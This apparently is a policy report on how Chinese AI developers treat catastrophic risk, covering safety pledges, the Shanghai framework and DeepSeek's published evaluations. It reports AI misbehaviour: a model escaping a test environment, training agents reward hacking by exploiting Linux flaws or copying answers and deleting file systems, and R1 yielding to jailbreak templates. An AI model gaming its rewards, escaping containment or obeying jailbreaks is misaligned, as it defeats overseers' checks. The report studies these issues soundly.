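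Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, told an audience in Wuzhen in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of machines only when the machines approached human intelligence. "Unexpectedly, we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary," he said. He is chief scientist at RealAI, which sells AI security, so he gains if others share his concern.

Logogram argues that such remarks are unlikely to be aimed at foreign readers, as those readers sometimes suspect, because most come from Chinese-language speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. Some experts may want to look farsighted, especially those who took up the subject recently and have done little work on it. Huang, who published his first article a decade ago, does not fit that description well.

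The same people tend to sign international appeals, including the joint statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The best-known Chinese signatories were Yao and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu who had moved to Tsinghua University. None of the prominent signatories was the serving head of a major Chinese lab.

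The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign either, so their Chinese counterparts' absence is weak evidence about China. The gap is clearer in a one-sentence appeal from May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. All three lab heads signed it. Zeng Yi did too, but most of the Chinese signatories were academics.

### How Western warnings reach Chinese readers

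Chinese developers almost certainly know what Western researchers fear. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examines 61 Chinese articles and posts about four essays that predict superintelligence within a few years. Two of the essays drew more than 20 articles each and probably reached over a million readers: "AI 2027", a scenario of a race between the United States and China, and "The Adolescence of Technology", by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. In 85% of the articles and posts, the writer summarised the essay without taking a side.

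All four essays discuss competition between the US and China at length, but only 43% of the Chinese sources mentioned it, and only 18% of those covering Amodei's essay did. The financial site Wall Street News published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but omitted the paragraph calling the Chinese Communist Party a threat. A recruitment firm translated "CCP" as "large state entities". The originals are freely available in China and some writers did discuss the rivalry, so the study attributes the changes and omissions more to caution among writers and editors than to official orders.

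These cuts may have made a later quarrel worse. Amodei believes that AI is very dangerous and that democracies must stay ahead of China in building it, but readers of the trimmed versions saw mostly the first belief. At a conference in Seoul in the summer of 2026, Irene Zhang explained the second belief to a Chinese man who had spent years working around AI. Baffled, he asked, "It's this straightforward? Then … nothing else?" By September, many Chinese technologists online had decided that American talk of catastrophe was alarmist or anti-Chinese.

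贺一 (2026) had made a related charge in July in *AI失控，反噬开始*, an essay for the magazine 南风窗. 贺一 argues that Silicon Valley says AI is too dangerous to fall into irresponsible hands, and uses that danger as a reason to keep the technology for itself. This is a fair challenge to the companies' motives, though they could be right about the danger even if they benefit from warning about it. 贺一 also treats the Hugging Face attack as a real failure of control.

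The AI Frontiers study appeared in May, before that attack and the September quarrel, so the sympathetic coverage it found may have faded. But on 10 September the state news site Guangming Online still carried a report that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig (2026) translates the report in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*.

### Why company leaders say so little

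The most direct evidence comes from conversations at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026. Graylin and colleagues report that frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. They follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. Loss of control is largely missing from their priorities, though some safety institutions have begun to take it up. The interviewees are unnamed, so this is an informed visitor's impression rather than a survey.

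If that is how the labs think, they have no reason to raise loss of control, which their regulator does not test for. But the state has raised it itself. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the idea to a safety framework that officials issued in September 2024, which said future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". A company that only wanted to repeat the government's line could therefore talk about loss of control as often as it liked.

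The compliance explanation can still hold if companies act on what officials inspect and ignore what they only recommend. The frameworks are only advisory, but a chatbot has to pass the content tests before launch. Guidelines from May 2026 offer a way to check this explanation, because they tell developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. If officials enforce the guidelines and the labs then start to talk about losing control of agents, compliance was probably the reason for their earlier silence.

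Official signals also conflict. In September 2026, Beijing dismissed American warnings as "fearmongering". That month the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay mainly about the use of deepfakes and influence operations to upset social stability. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) points out that cyberthreats came second in the essay and human extinction did not appear. An executive could find official support either for speaking about loss of control or for keeping quiet.

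People at the labs often blame a shortage of chips. Several told Graylin that labs with few resources are more likely to cut corners, and that Washington would let China have more computing power if it cared about safety. The shortage is real. Liang told investors that DeepSeek would need about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips just to train a model as large as the biggest in the world, before doing any research. But the argument suits companies that want export controls lifted, and it explains the lack of safety tests much better than the lack of warnings from founders, which require no chips. Zhipu also found the money for recursive self-improvement, and a lab with limited resources can choose to spend some of them on safety testing.

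Another explanation is that Chinese developers imagine AGI as a tool for doing human work, which is also how Graylin heard them describe it. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment sees a similar difference between governments. Interviewed in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), he says Americans take each new event as a sign of whether AGI is near, while China's leaders see AI as something that helps many industries.

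But Liang, Wu and Chen Deli all expect AI to be more than a tool. The modest definition isn't very reassuring either, because software that can do all human work can do a hacker's or a weapons chemist's. Chen's own warning about society depended only on AI being good at people's jobs.

Thompson also interviewed Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who thinks Chinese labs take AGI more seriously than most people believe and see themselves as fast followers. American labs face the hard problems of alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend) and security, and the Chinese labs "think they can piggyback on that work". This would explain how a company can aim for AGI and still say little about its dangers. The plan is risky because a safeguard that works on one company's model may fail on another's, and Chinese models already misbehave in tests. In August, Moonshot's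 Kimi K3 got out of a British AI Security Institute test environment.

Speaking out can also be politically risky. Logogram notes that prudent people in China avoid contradicting Party guidelines, though they have considerable room on questions the leadership has not settled. Liu broke off his description of communism, saying he was worried about the censors, but he was afraid to discuss politics, not runaway AI. His post stayed online and state-owned Yicai covered it sympathetically. Zeng has talked about extinction for years without losing his positions. Founders with a licence to protect may still be more careful than professors.

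DeepSeek suspended its second funding round after Liang's talk to investors leaked and posts about his comments went viral, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*. The comments that caused the trouble were about China's reliance on Nvidia chips and how far it lags behind the United States, so the episode shows the danger of candour but doesn't show that talking about catastrophe is dangerous. The round went ahead in October.

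Since September, Chinese executives have had another reason not to warn of catastrophe. They risk sounding like Amodei, whom many of their own engineers regard as an enemy. This can explain only recent caution, because the labs were quiet long before then. Tang's warning in November also shows that a founder can raise the subject without adopting Anthropic's politics.

The last explanation is that executives are more cautious because shareholders and customers are listening. Zhipu and MiniMax have shareholders, Moonshot wants them, and all of the companies need customers. The evidence is circumstantial, but the timing fits DeepSeek, which had no outside investors when Chen spoke at Wuzhen. Shareholders may not silence executives, however. Anthropic warned of existential dangers in the prospectus for its own share sale, as Thorbecke notes, and Tang spoke about human oversight ten months after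 Zhipu listed.

Compliance and the hope of borrowing American solutions best explain why the labs have treated catastrophic risk as someone else's responsibility. The other pressures make it easier for them to continue doing so, but none of these pressures amounts to a ban on discussing the risk.

### Is it the same "safety"?

Foreign readers may misunderstand Chinese companies even when they do talk about safety. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, argued in 2025 that Western researchers were too quick to see agreement. His example was a safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment had written that the pledge showed "a surprising consensus" with American developers on safeguards. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written that China cared about the same safety risks.

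Colville compared the pledge with China's technical standards for public chatbots, which ten of the 17 signatories had helped draft. The standards require a company to test its model with at least 2,000 questions and to update the questions at least once a month. This is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and the companies had promised it in their pledge. In practice, it can mean checking whether a model's answers treat calls for human rights as a possible threat to state power, and democratisation in Taiwan as undermining national unity. Both checks appear in a set of sample questions partly written by a body that helped draft the standards.

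He then asked chatbots from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named no programmes and instead praised the government's work, which was the safe answer by the sample questions' standard. Alibaba's named some but also recommended official initiatives.

Others reply that the technical work overlaps regardless of politics. In the WAIC collection, Triolo calls the two countries' underlying technical problems "remarkably similar", because both have to evaluate increasingly autonomous systems. Kristy Loke, in the same collection, points out that Xi divides AI's risks into those inside the system and those outside it, which roughly matches the Western division between loss of control and misuse. The third version of China's AI safety framework, from September 2026, discusses problems unrelated to censorship, including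 models that deceive people, resist being shut down or deliberately do badly on tests.

Practice at censorship helps most with preventing misuse. Engineers can train a model to refuse a question about nerve gas in much the same way as a question about Taiwan, so a company that has had to train models to avoid political topics for years should be good at training them to refuse dangerous requests. But someone still has to write the questions about nerve gas, and the filing system gives companies little reason to do so. Censorship practice helps much less with loss of control, because a model can give approved answers to all 2,000 questions and still hide what it is able to do.

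Colville also objects that some safety researchers count it as a catastrophe in itself if AI helps an authoritarian government control what people know. On that view, a lab that makes its model politically obedient would be adding to one of the dangers, even if it used the same techniques to prevent the others.

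## What safety commitments have the companies signed?

Zhipu signed an international safety pledge in May 2024, before the December 2024 pledge that Singer praised and Colville doubted. The earlier pledge had stricter terms.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 Britain and South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit, the successor to the Bletchley meeting. On 21 May they announced that 16 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu was the only Chinese company on the list. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the people behind the commitments had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, and does not take those companies' absence from the list as proof that they were uninterested.

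The main duty was to publish a safety framework, a document in which a developer ties dangerous capabilities to tests, safeguards and decisions about release. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to:

1. Assess the risks of its models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training.
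2. Set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them and give examples.
3. Explain how its safeguards will keep risks below those thresholds.
4. Set out in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, where no safeguard is good enough, the company must not develop or release the model at all.

The companies also promised to give staff clear responsibilities and enough resources, to report publicly on how they were carrying out the commitments, and to explain what part outsiders play in judging their models. The last promise is loosely worded, because a company has to explain how outsiders are involved "if at all" and can comply by saying that they are not involved. Each company also chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed one. But once the thresholds are public, anyone can notice when a company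 ignores or changes them.

Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed on 7 February 2025, the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported. 01.AI develops open models and was founded by Kai-Fu Lee, a former Google executive. Both companies signed three days before the Paris summit, which was the deadline for publishing a framework.

### The Chinese commitments

The AIIA, the industry alliance connected with CAICT, issued its own commitments in December 2024. The 17 signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent, Zhipu and Volcano Engine, which is ByteDance's cloud business. Moonshot did not sign. The list is easy to misread because it uses legal names. One English version lists DeepSeek as "Beijing DeepQuest" and MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu".

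Companies that signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) made six promises:

1. To put a named leader and specialised teams in charge of AI safety, define "realistic safety risk baselines", and manage risks throughout a model's development and use, with suitable measures for open-source projects.
2. To have red teams test models before each release or update.
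3. To protect training data from poisoning (tampering meant to corrupt what a model learns) and to encrypt the data they handle in operation.
4. To look for weaknesses in their computing infrastructure and prepare for emergencies.
5. To tell the public what a model can do, where its limits lie and what risks it carries.
6. To research the risks of new applications, including "uncontrollable elements" in agents and embodied AI, and share the findings.

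The preamble gives a reason for the commitments: "self-discipline commitments are key to earning the trust of the global community". Foreign readers were therefore part of the intended audience from the start.

In July 2025 CnAISDA, the network that represents China abroad on AI safety, launched a revised version of the commitments at its World Artificial Intelligence Conference session. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) compares it with the original. (Concordia AI is a Beijing-based organisation that reports on AI safety in China and tests frontier models.) The first five promises did not change. The sixth now covers preventing risks in "frontier fields" and assessing the abuse of AI in high-risk situations, but it no longer mentions agents or embodied AI. A new seventh promise commits companies to join international discussions of AI safety.

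*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) suggests that the line about abuse may refer indirectly to catastrophic misuse. But the revised text does not define the frontier risks, so a company could meet the promise by studying deepfake fraud without ever testing whether its model can help someone create a dangerous pathogen.

Five more companies signed in 2025: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None is a leading developer of frontier models, so their signatures did little to extend the commitments to the labs where the gravest risks would arise. It is unclear whether DeepSeek is still a signatory. Concordia AI adds these five to the original 17, which included DeepSeek, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes DeepSeek as conspicuously absent from the second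 round. Both could be right if the alliance kept the old signatures without asking companies to renew them.

CAICT and the AIIA also opened a website with short summaries of 43 practices that companies use to carry out the commitments. Concordia AI found the summaries fairly generic, with little detail about what any one company does.

In early February 2026, 13 companies signed separate AIIA commitments on agent safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* mentions the signing but doesn't name the companies or give the terms. At the time, an AI agent called OpenClaw was spreading rapidly in China, and on 5 February a government vulnerability database warned that some versions were insecure. In March, the national cybersecurity emergency team added that instructions hidden in web pages could make the agent leak data.

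| Date | Commitments | Chinese signatories | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Seoul | 1 | Severe risks from frontier models, which each company specifies |
| December 2024 | AIIA, first version | 17 | Unreliable models, data poisoning and leaks, insecure infrastructure; research on agents and embodied AI |
| February 2025 | Seoul, with later signatories | 3 | Same as May 2024 |
| July 2025 | AIIA, revised | 22, by Concordia AI's count | First five areas unchanged; adds abuse in high-risk situations, drops the mention of agents and embodied AI |
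| February 2026 | AIIA, on agents | 13 | Safety of AI agents |

### How much of a consensus?

Singer based his finding of a "surprising consensus" on similar and sometimes identical language in the two pledges. He concluded that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | AIIA, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for "severe and novel threats" | By specialists before a release or update, with priority for general abilities and reliability in fields such as health care and finance |
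| Safety teams | Assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | Name a leader and set up specialised teams |
| Transparency | Publish a safety framework; report capabilities and limits | Disclose safety measures, capabilities, limits and risks |
| Thresholds | Define intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Stopping | No development or release if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | No clause |
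| Outside review | External red-teaming; explain what part outsiders play, if any | Only a general reference to "the oversight of all stakeholders" |
| Reporting | Share sensitive details with trusted parties such as the home government; encourage outsiders to report flaws | Identify and report weaknesses in infrastructure, to an unnamed recipient |
| Penalties | None | None |

Singer is right about safety teams and transparency, and in places the Chinese text is firmer than the Seoul text. It requires a named leader, gives more detail on data and infrastructure, and has a line on open-source projects, which the Seoul text lacks. Outsiders can check the promise about teams fairly easily. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that ByteDance had a new safety department, almost two years after Volcano Engine signed.

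The AIIA text doesn't mention severe threats, although Singer describes both sets of companies as promising to use red teams to identify them. For red-teaming of large models, it gives priority to understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in industry, education, health care, finance and law. Such a test would penalize errors such as misreading an X-ray, but a model that gives accurate instructions for growing a pathogen might still do well.

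The Seoul and AIIA commitments differ most on whether a company must hold back a dangerous model. Suppose a company discovers just before launch that its new model can talk an amateur through making a nerve agent, and that none of its safeguards reliably prevents this. If the company has kept the Seoul commitments, it has already published a threshold for this kind of danger and must now hold the model back. The AIIA commitments require it to test the model, put somebody in charge of safety and inform the public of potential risks, but they would still allow it to launch.

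Singer noticed the missing red lines. He suggested that China wants AI to strengthen its economy, and that red lines could look too restrictive while the government is trying to show it will not repeat its earlier crackdown on technology companies. This would explain why a state-backed alliance left them out, but not why individual companies set none of their own, especially Zhipu, which had promised in Seoul to do so.

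Neither pledge carries a penalty for breaking it, whereas a company that skips the CAC's filing procedure can lose its service. Singer argues that the Chinese promises still carry particular weight because CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and Chinese companies usually follow the government's priorities. That may be true, but a promise to set "realistic" baselines is so vague that the ministry would struggle to show a company had broken it.

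Staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, MiniMax and Huawei have since contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which contains much of what the AIIA text lacks. The report, whose leaders included Zeng Yi, recommends that developers set capability thresholds in advance where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, and keep the option of shutting a system down. It also calls for a way to check whether companies keep their safety commitments. According to a disclaimer, the report does not represent the position of any contributor's employer.

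### Yellow lines and red lines

The fullest Chinese attempt to work out when a developer should stop came from a laboratory that had signed neither pledge. Zhou Bowen's "AI-45° Law" holds that safety should keep pace with capability, and it came with two kinds of proposed limit. A red line marks an outcome nobody should accept, and a yellow line before it serves as an early warning. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) presents the yellow line as an extension of schemes such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. A model below the line needs only basic testing, while a model above it needs stricter checks.

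In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI turned the idea into a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which they offered to developers as a guideline. Version 1.0 covers seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical dangers
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research and development that escapes human control
- strategic deception and scheming, in which a model hides its aims
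- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

The last four all concern loss of control, which the AIIA commitments mention only in a phrase about "uncontrollable elements". Version 2.0 followed in July 2026, with red lines for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control.

A developer using the framework works through six stages. It identifies the risks, sets thresholds, analyses how close the model is to them, decides which zone the model belongs in, reduces the risk, and keeps the process under review through committees and clear lines of responsibility. To model a threat, it considers the combination of the deployment environment (where and how people use the model), the threat source (who or what could cause the harm) and the enabling capability (what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen). The same model can be more dangerous in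 one setting than in another, so the developer can't judge the risk from a test score alone.

The zone determines what the developer has to do. In the green zone it can release the model with standard precautions. In the yellow zone it needs specific authorisation and stronger safeguards, such as checking users' identities, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and supervising where customers deploy it. In the red zone the framework calls for extraordinary measures, such as restrictions on further development or on release. The developer keeps reducing risk until the remaining risk is acceptable.

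One of the framework's red lines, for example, is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Suppose a company is about to launch a chatbot that is unusually good at laboratory science. The environment is a public website where anyone can open an account. The threat source might be a person with some training who wants to grow a dangerous pathogen but whose experiments keep failing. The enabling capability is the one that person lacks, which is the ability to work out why the experiments fail.

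The company would then test for that capability. The framework prescribes benchmarks including WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological weapons, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks such as working with laboratory protocols. Suppose the tests show that the chatbot can solve some of the person's problems but can't guide an amateur through the whole process. The company might place it in the yellow zone, add identity checks and filters, test it again with these in place, and launch it only after someone with the authority to refuse has approved. If a later version could guide the amateur from start to finish, it would cross the red line and the company should hold it back.

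The hard step is deciding which zone a model's scores put it in. A benchmark measures how many questions the model answers correctly, while the red line concerns what a person could do with the model's help. Someone has to judge how the two relate, and a company eager to launch has a reason to judge leniently.

The laboratory has applied the framework to its own models and to other developers'. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed 18 models and found none over a red line, though most had entered the yellow zone for persuasion. An update with the same title (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) included new tests in five areas. A yellow rating does not oblige a developer to do anything, because the framework binds only those who choose to adopt it.

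### Has any company published its own framework?

As of December 2026, no Chinese company appears to have published its own safety framework. The three that signed the Seoul commitments, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had promised to do so by February 2025. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists frameworks from 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but none from these three.

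France's Mistral, America's Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi also broke the promise, having published no frameworks. MiniMax and 01.AI signed late, but that is a poor excuse, because Nvidia and the American start-up Magic joined at the same time and both have published frameworks.

Singer had hoped that more Chinese companies would sign in Paris and publish frameworks alongside their Western counterparts. Two signed in the days before the summit, but the frameworks did not follow. In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, found no frameworks at Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits five companies, all American, with publishing and updating fuller frameworks, but criticises even these as weak because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement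 of who decides.

Zhipu has come closest. In November 2026, three of its employees and five people from Concordia AI produced guidance on releasing open-weight models, as a companion to version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) argues that applying the yellow zone to such models is flawed because identity checks and filters no longer protect anyone once people can download the weights. It therefore recommends lower thresholds for open models. Under the guidance, developers can release a green model in full, but a yellow one only in stages or to approved users. They cannot release a red one until they have evaluated it again.

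Zhipu had already done something similar with GLM-5.3 in August. It first gave the model to vetted security partners, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues cite the release as an example of good practice.

The guidance still falls short of what Zhipu promised in Seoul. It makes recommendations to developers in general but does not commit Zhipu to follow them with its next model. It takes its red lines from the Shanghai framework and does not name anyone at Zhipu who can halt a release. Without a commitment to follow the guidance, outsiders cannot tell whether the caution over GLM-5.3 followed a rule that will apply to later models or was a decision about one model.

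It also offers little on loss of control, the danger that Zhipu's own founder has raised. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their list of risks because they saw no substantial evidence that releasing a model's weights makes it worse. That is sensible for guidance about open weights, and they keep the Shanghai framework's red lines on loss of control. They also say that a model in the red zone may call for restrictions on development, but the steps they spell out for such a model concern its release and what to do if the weights are already public. Zhipu is investing in AI that helps build its own successors, and if people lost control of that process, it could happen on the company's own computers before there was anything to release.

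## What safety testing and research do the companies publish?

A company that has no safety framework can still test its models and publish the results, usually in a technical report or a model card. A technical report explains how the company built a model and how well it performs, and a model card is a shorter summary for users. DeepSeek published a detailed safety evaluation of its R1 model in 2025. Its latest technical report has much less about whether the model refuses dangerous requests, but a good deal about AI agents that cheat during training.

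### DeepSeek's evaluation of R1

DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 20 January 2025. That September, *Nature* published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), whose many co-authors include Liang Wenfeng and Chen Deli. They warn that users can trick R1 into giving dangerous answers, such as plans for making explosives, and that its stronger reasoning makes such plans easier to carry out. They add that anyone can weaken a public model's protections by fine-tuning it (training it further). They rate R1's own safety as "moderate", comparable with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as "superior" when DeepSeek's filter is running.

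The evidence for these ratings is in a safety report appended to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the paper. DeepSeek first describes the filter on its own chatbot. After each exchange, software compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to another model, DeepSeek-V3, along with eleven standards for judging the answer. The system can withdraw the exchange depending on V3's assessment.

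The standards mix safety with security, as does the Chinese word *anquan*, which can mean either. One standard covers gambling and drugs in the same sentence that forbids help with making weapons or controlled biochemicals. Others require answers to comply with local policies, rule out predictions that might upset the public, such as a stock market crash, and forbid instructions for getting around network restrictions. The same review should therefore catch both instructions for making weapons and advice on evading Chinese internet censorship.

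DeepSeek then tested R1 with and without the filter and compared it with other models.

| Test | R1 alone | R1 with filter | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on six public benchmarks (higher is safer) | 85.9% | 95.0% | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| Unsafe answers to 1,120 in-house questions | 25.2% | 8.5% | 22.0% | 10.7% |
| Score across 50 languages (higher is safer) | 74.2% | 85.9% | 75.2% | 88.3% |
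| Unsafe answers to in-house questions combined with jailbreaks | 85.9% | 4.3% | 30.4% | 26.2% |

R1 scored about 95% or better on five of the six public benchmarks, which cover subjects such as bias, fraud and self-harm. On the sixth, HarmBench, it scored 89% with the filter and 35% without it. DeepSeek attributes the low score to copyright questions, where R1 would write out the lyrics of a song such as "What a Wonderful World" instead of refusing. If that is the main reason, the score is less alarming, but DeepSeek doesn't say how much of it copyright explains.

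For the in-house test, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English. The subjects range from terrorism and cybercrime to marital fidelity. GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and in a sample its labels matched people's more than 95% of the time. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to about a quarter of the questions, compared with 17.6% for DeepSeek-V3. The two models share the same base, so R1's extra training in reasoning may have made it less safe. The filter cut R1's unsafe answers to 8.5% but raised refusals from 5.6% to 27.3%.

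DeepSeek also translated the questions into 50 languages and found none in which R1 was especially weak. R1 did much worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, for example by asking it to play a character who has no rules. DeepSeek collected 2,232 jailbreak templates and combined them at random with its questions. R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time without the filter. The filter cut this to 4.3%, mostly because the system refused 87.3% of the requests.

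The "moderate" rating therefore holds for plain questions but not for jailbreaks, where R1 without the filter gave unsafe answers nearly three times as often as GPT-4o. That comparison somewhat disadvantages R1, because the figures for other companies' models include any filters those companies use. But R1 also gave unsafe answers more than twice as often as V3, whose rate without the filter was 36.4%. The filter does not protect R1 once somebody has downloaded the weights. DeepSeek acknowledges this and advises developers to build a similar filter, but somebody who wants plans for explosives has no reason to do so.

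Four of the six benchmark scores come from HELM, a testing site run by Stanford University, and DeepSeek recorded them in April 2025, three months after it released the weights. DeepSeek may have run other tests before then, but the published evaluation as a whole could not have informed the decision to release the weights.

All these tests measure whether R1 will answer a dangerous question, not how useful its answer would be to someone with dangerous intentions. If R1 refuses to explain how to break into a hospital's network, DeepSeek counts the refusal as safe, but the refusal doesn't show how well R1 could hack if someone trained it to stop refusing. DeepSeek raised that danger in the *Nature* paper but did not measure it. It also did not test whether R1 deceives its own developers. Its list of harms includes deception only as a form of psychological harm to people.

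### What DeepSeek published later

The model card that DeepSeek (2026) issued for V4 in April includes no safety test results. It covers the model's design, licence, intended uses and training data, and describes how the company tries to remove personal information from that data. V4 was much stronger than R1. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the model performed comparably to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in programming contests, the first time an open model had matched a closed one at that task. DeepSeek had signed the AIIA's promise to tell the public what risks its models carry, and publishing this card is not enough to meet that commitment.

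In September 2026 DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, again with open weights. The table of contents of its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), lists no chapter on safety, but the report gives scores on three cybersecurity benchmarks. The model improved sharply on all three. It scored 62.8% on SEC-Bench Pro, up from 30.9% for V4-Flash, and 15.3% on ExploitGym, up from 1.8%. It scored 88.1% on CyberGym, beating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which remained well ahead on the other two.

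DeepSeek presents these results as an achievement, "a new state of the art among open-source models". It adds one sentence about the risk, encouraging people to use the abilities responsibly, for example to find and fix security flaws. Another developer could treat the same scores as a safety test. Under the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, a jump this large would be a reason to check whether the model had entered the yellow or red zone, which would affect how it was released. DeepSeek does not say what score, if any, would have led it to withhold the weights.

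DeepSeek's published evaluations of R1 covered whether the model refused harmful requests, but not what it could do if it complied. The evaluations it later published for V4.1-Flash measured hacking ability and included no refusal tests.

DeepSeek has at least begun to offer safety tools to other developers. A notice on its page for the V3.2 model (DeepSeek, 2025) now lists "model safety" among the services developers can build into their own chatbots, along with web search and text-to-speech. Such a service could help an honest developer who has no filter.

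### Agents that cheat

DeepSeek is more open about reward hacking, which means cheating on a task's measure of success instead of doing the task. Developers train AI agents on tasks in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and reward them when an automatic test passes. An agent that has to fix a bug in a program might find the official fix online and copy it. The test would still pass, and the reward would teach the agent to cheat again.

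*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes agents' attempts to cheat as frequent. Some agents exploited recently disclosed flaws in parts of the Linux operating system, and some got answers from servers that supply software packages. Others did damage without trying to cheat, deleting essential files or the entire file system. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, highlighted DeepSeek's countermeasures in October 2026.

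These checks begin before training, when AI agents build the coding tasks. One agent prepares the sandbox and removes any traces that would give away the solution. Several others attempt the task. Another agent then inspects the sandbox and the attempts for errors and ways to cheat. If it finds any, a repair agent fixes the task and the checks start again.

During training, each sandbox has its own security profile, which limits what programs inside it can do, and its own network rules. If an agent crashes the sandbox, DeepSeek counts the attempt as a failure and sends a "repercussion" signal to the training system. This is difficult at the scale of V4.1's training, which required millions of sandboxes at once, so DeepSeek also divides its machines into separate groups to limit how far damage can spread.

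DeepSeek takes precautions when it tests coding agents, too. It restricts their internet access, deletes the history of changes to each project, and removes leftover files that might contain answers. It still caught agents looking for exploits. In the CyberGym benchmark, for example, some took apart core packages of Ubuntu, a version of Linux, to search for vulnerabilities. DeepSeek asks other researchers to prioritise detecting this behaviour when they design benchmarks.

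DeepSeek deserves credit for publishing all this, but it gives no figures for how often agents cheated before and after the countermeasures, so outsiders cannot tell how well they worked. Most of the measures make cheating harder during training, but do not show whether the finished model would cheat if a customer's system made it possible. The barriers may also need constant repair, since one of the flaws the agents exploited was in AppArmor, the Linux security tool that DeepSeek uses for its sandbox profiles.

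Xiaomi has also tried to change the model's own tendencies. Its MiMo team noticed early on that the model was inclined to cheat. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the team added alignment examples partway through training and found that they improved the model's behaviour. The team also had a "hack agent" attack the training environments, fixed the weaknesses the agent found, and repeated the process until the agent could no longer succeed in any environment. This stopping point is a clearer standard than DeepSeek's, though a more capable agent might still find weaknesses.

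Companies have a commercial reason to study reward hacking, because an agent that learns to cheat learns less about the work customers will pay for. They have no similar reason to test whether a model could help someone grow a pathogen. This may help explain why DeepSeek wrote at length about reward hacking but said little about pathogen risk.

The research is still relevant to loss of control, especially for companies that pursue recursive self-improvement. In DeepSeek's system, AI already writes many of the training tasks, attempts them and inspects the results. If an inspecting agent misses a way to cheat, the next model may learn to use it.

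### Alibaba's account of its safety work

In April 2025 Alibaba and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a standards body under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, published a report on how the company makes its models safe. AI Safety in China summarised it and called it a rare look inside a major Chinese developer.

Alibaba starts by training its models on examples of good answers and on comparisons between better and worse ones. It tailors this material to Chinese regulations and culture, gives labelers detailed rulebooks, and keeps a record of their work. Before release, its own red teams attack the model. They use a platform called Moyu, which simulates real deployments, and RedChain, which automatically generates attacks that span several languages, media or turns of conversation.

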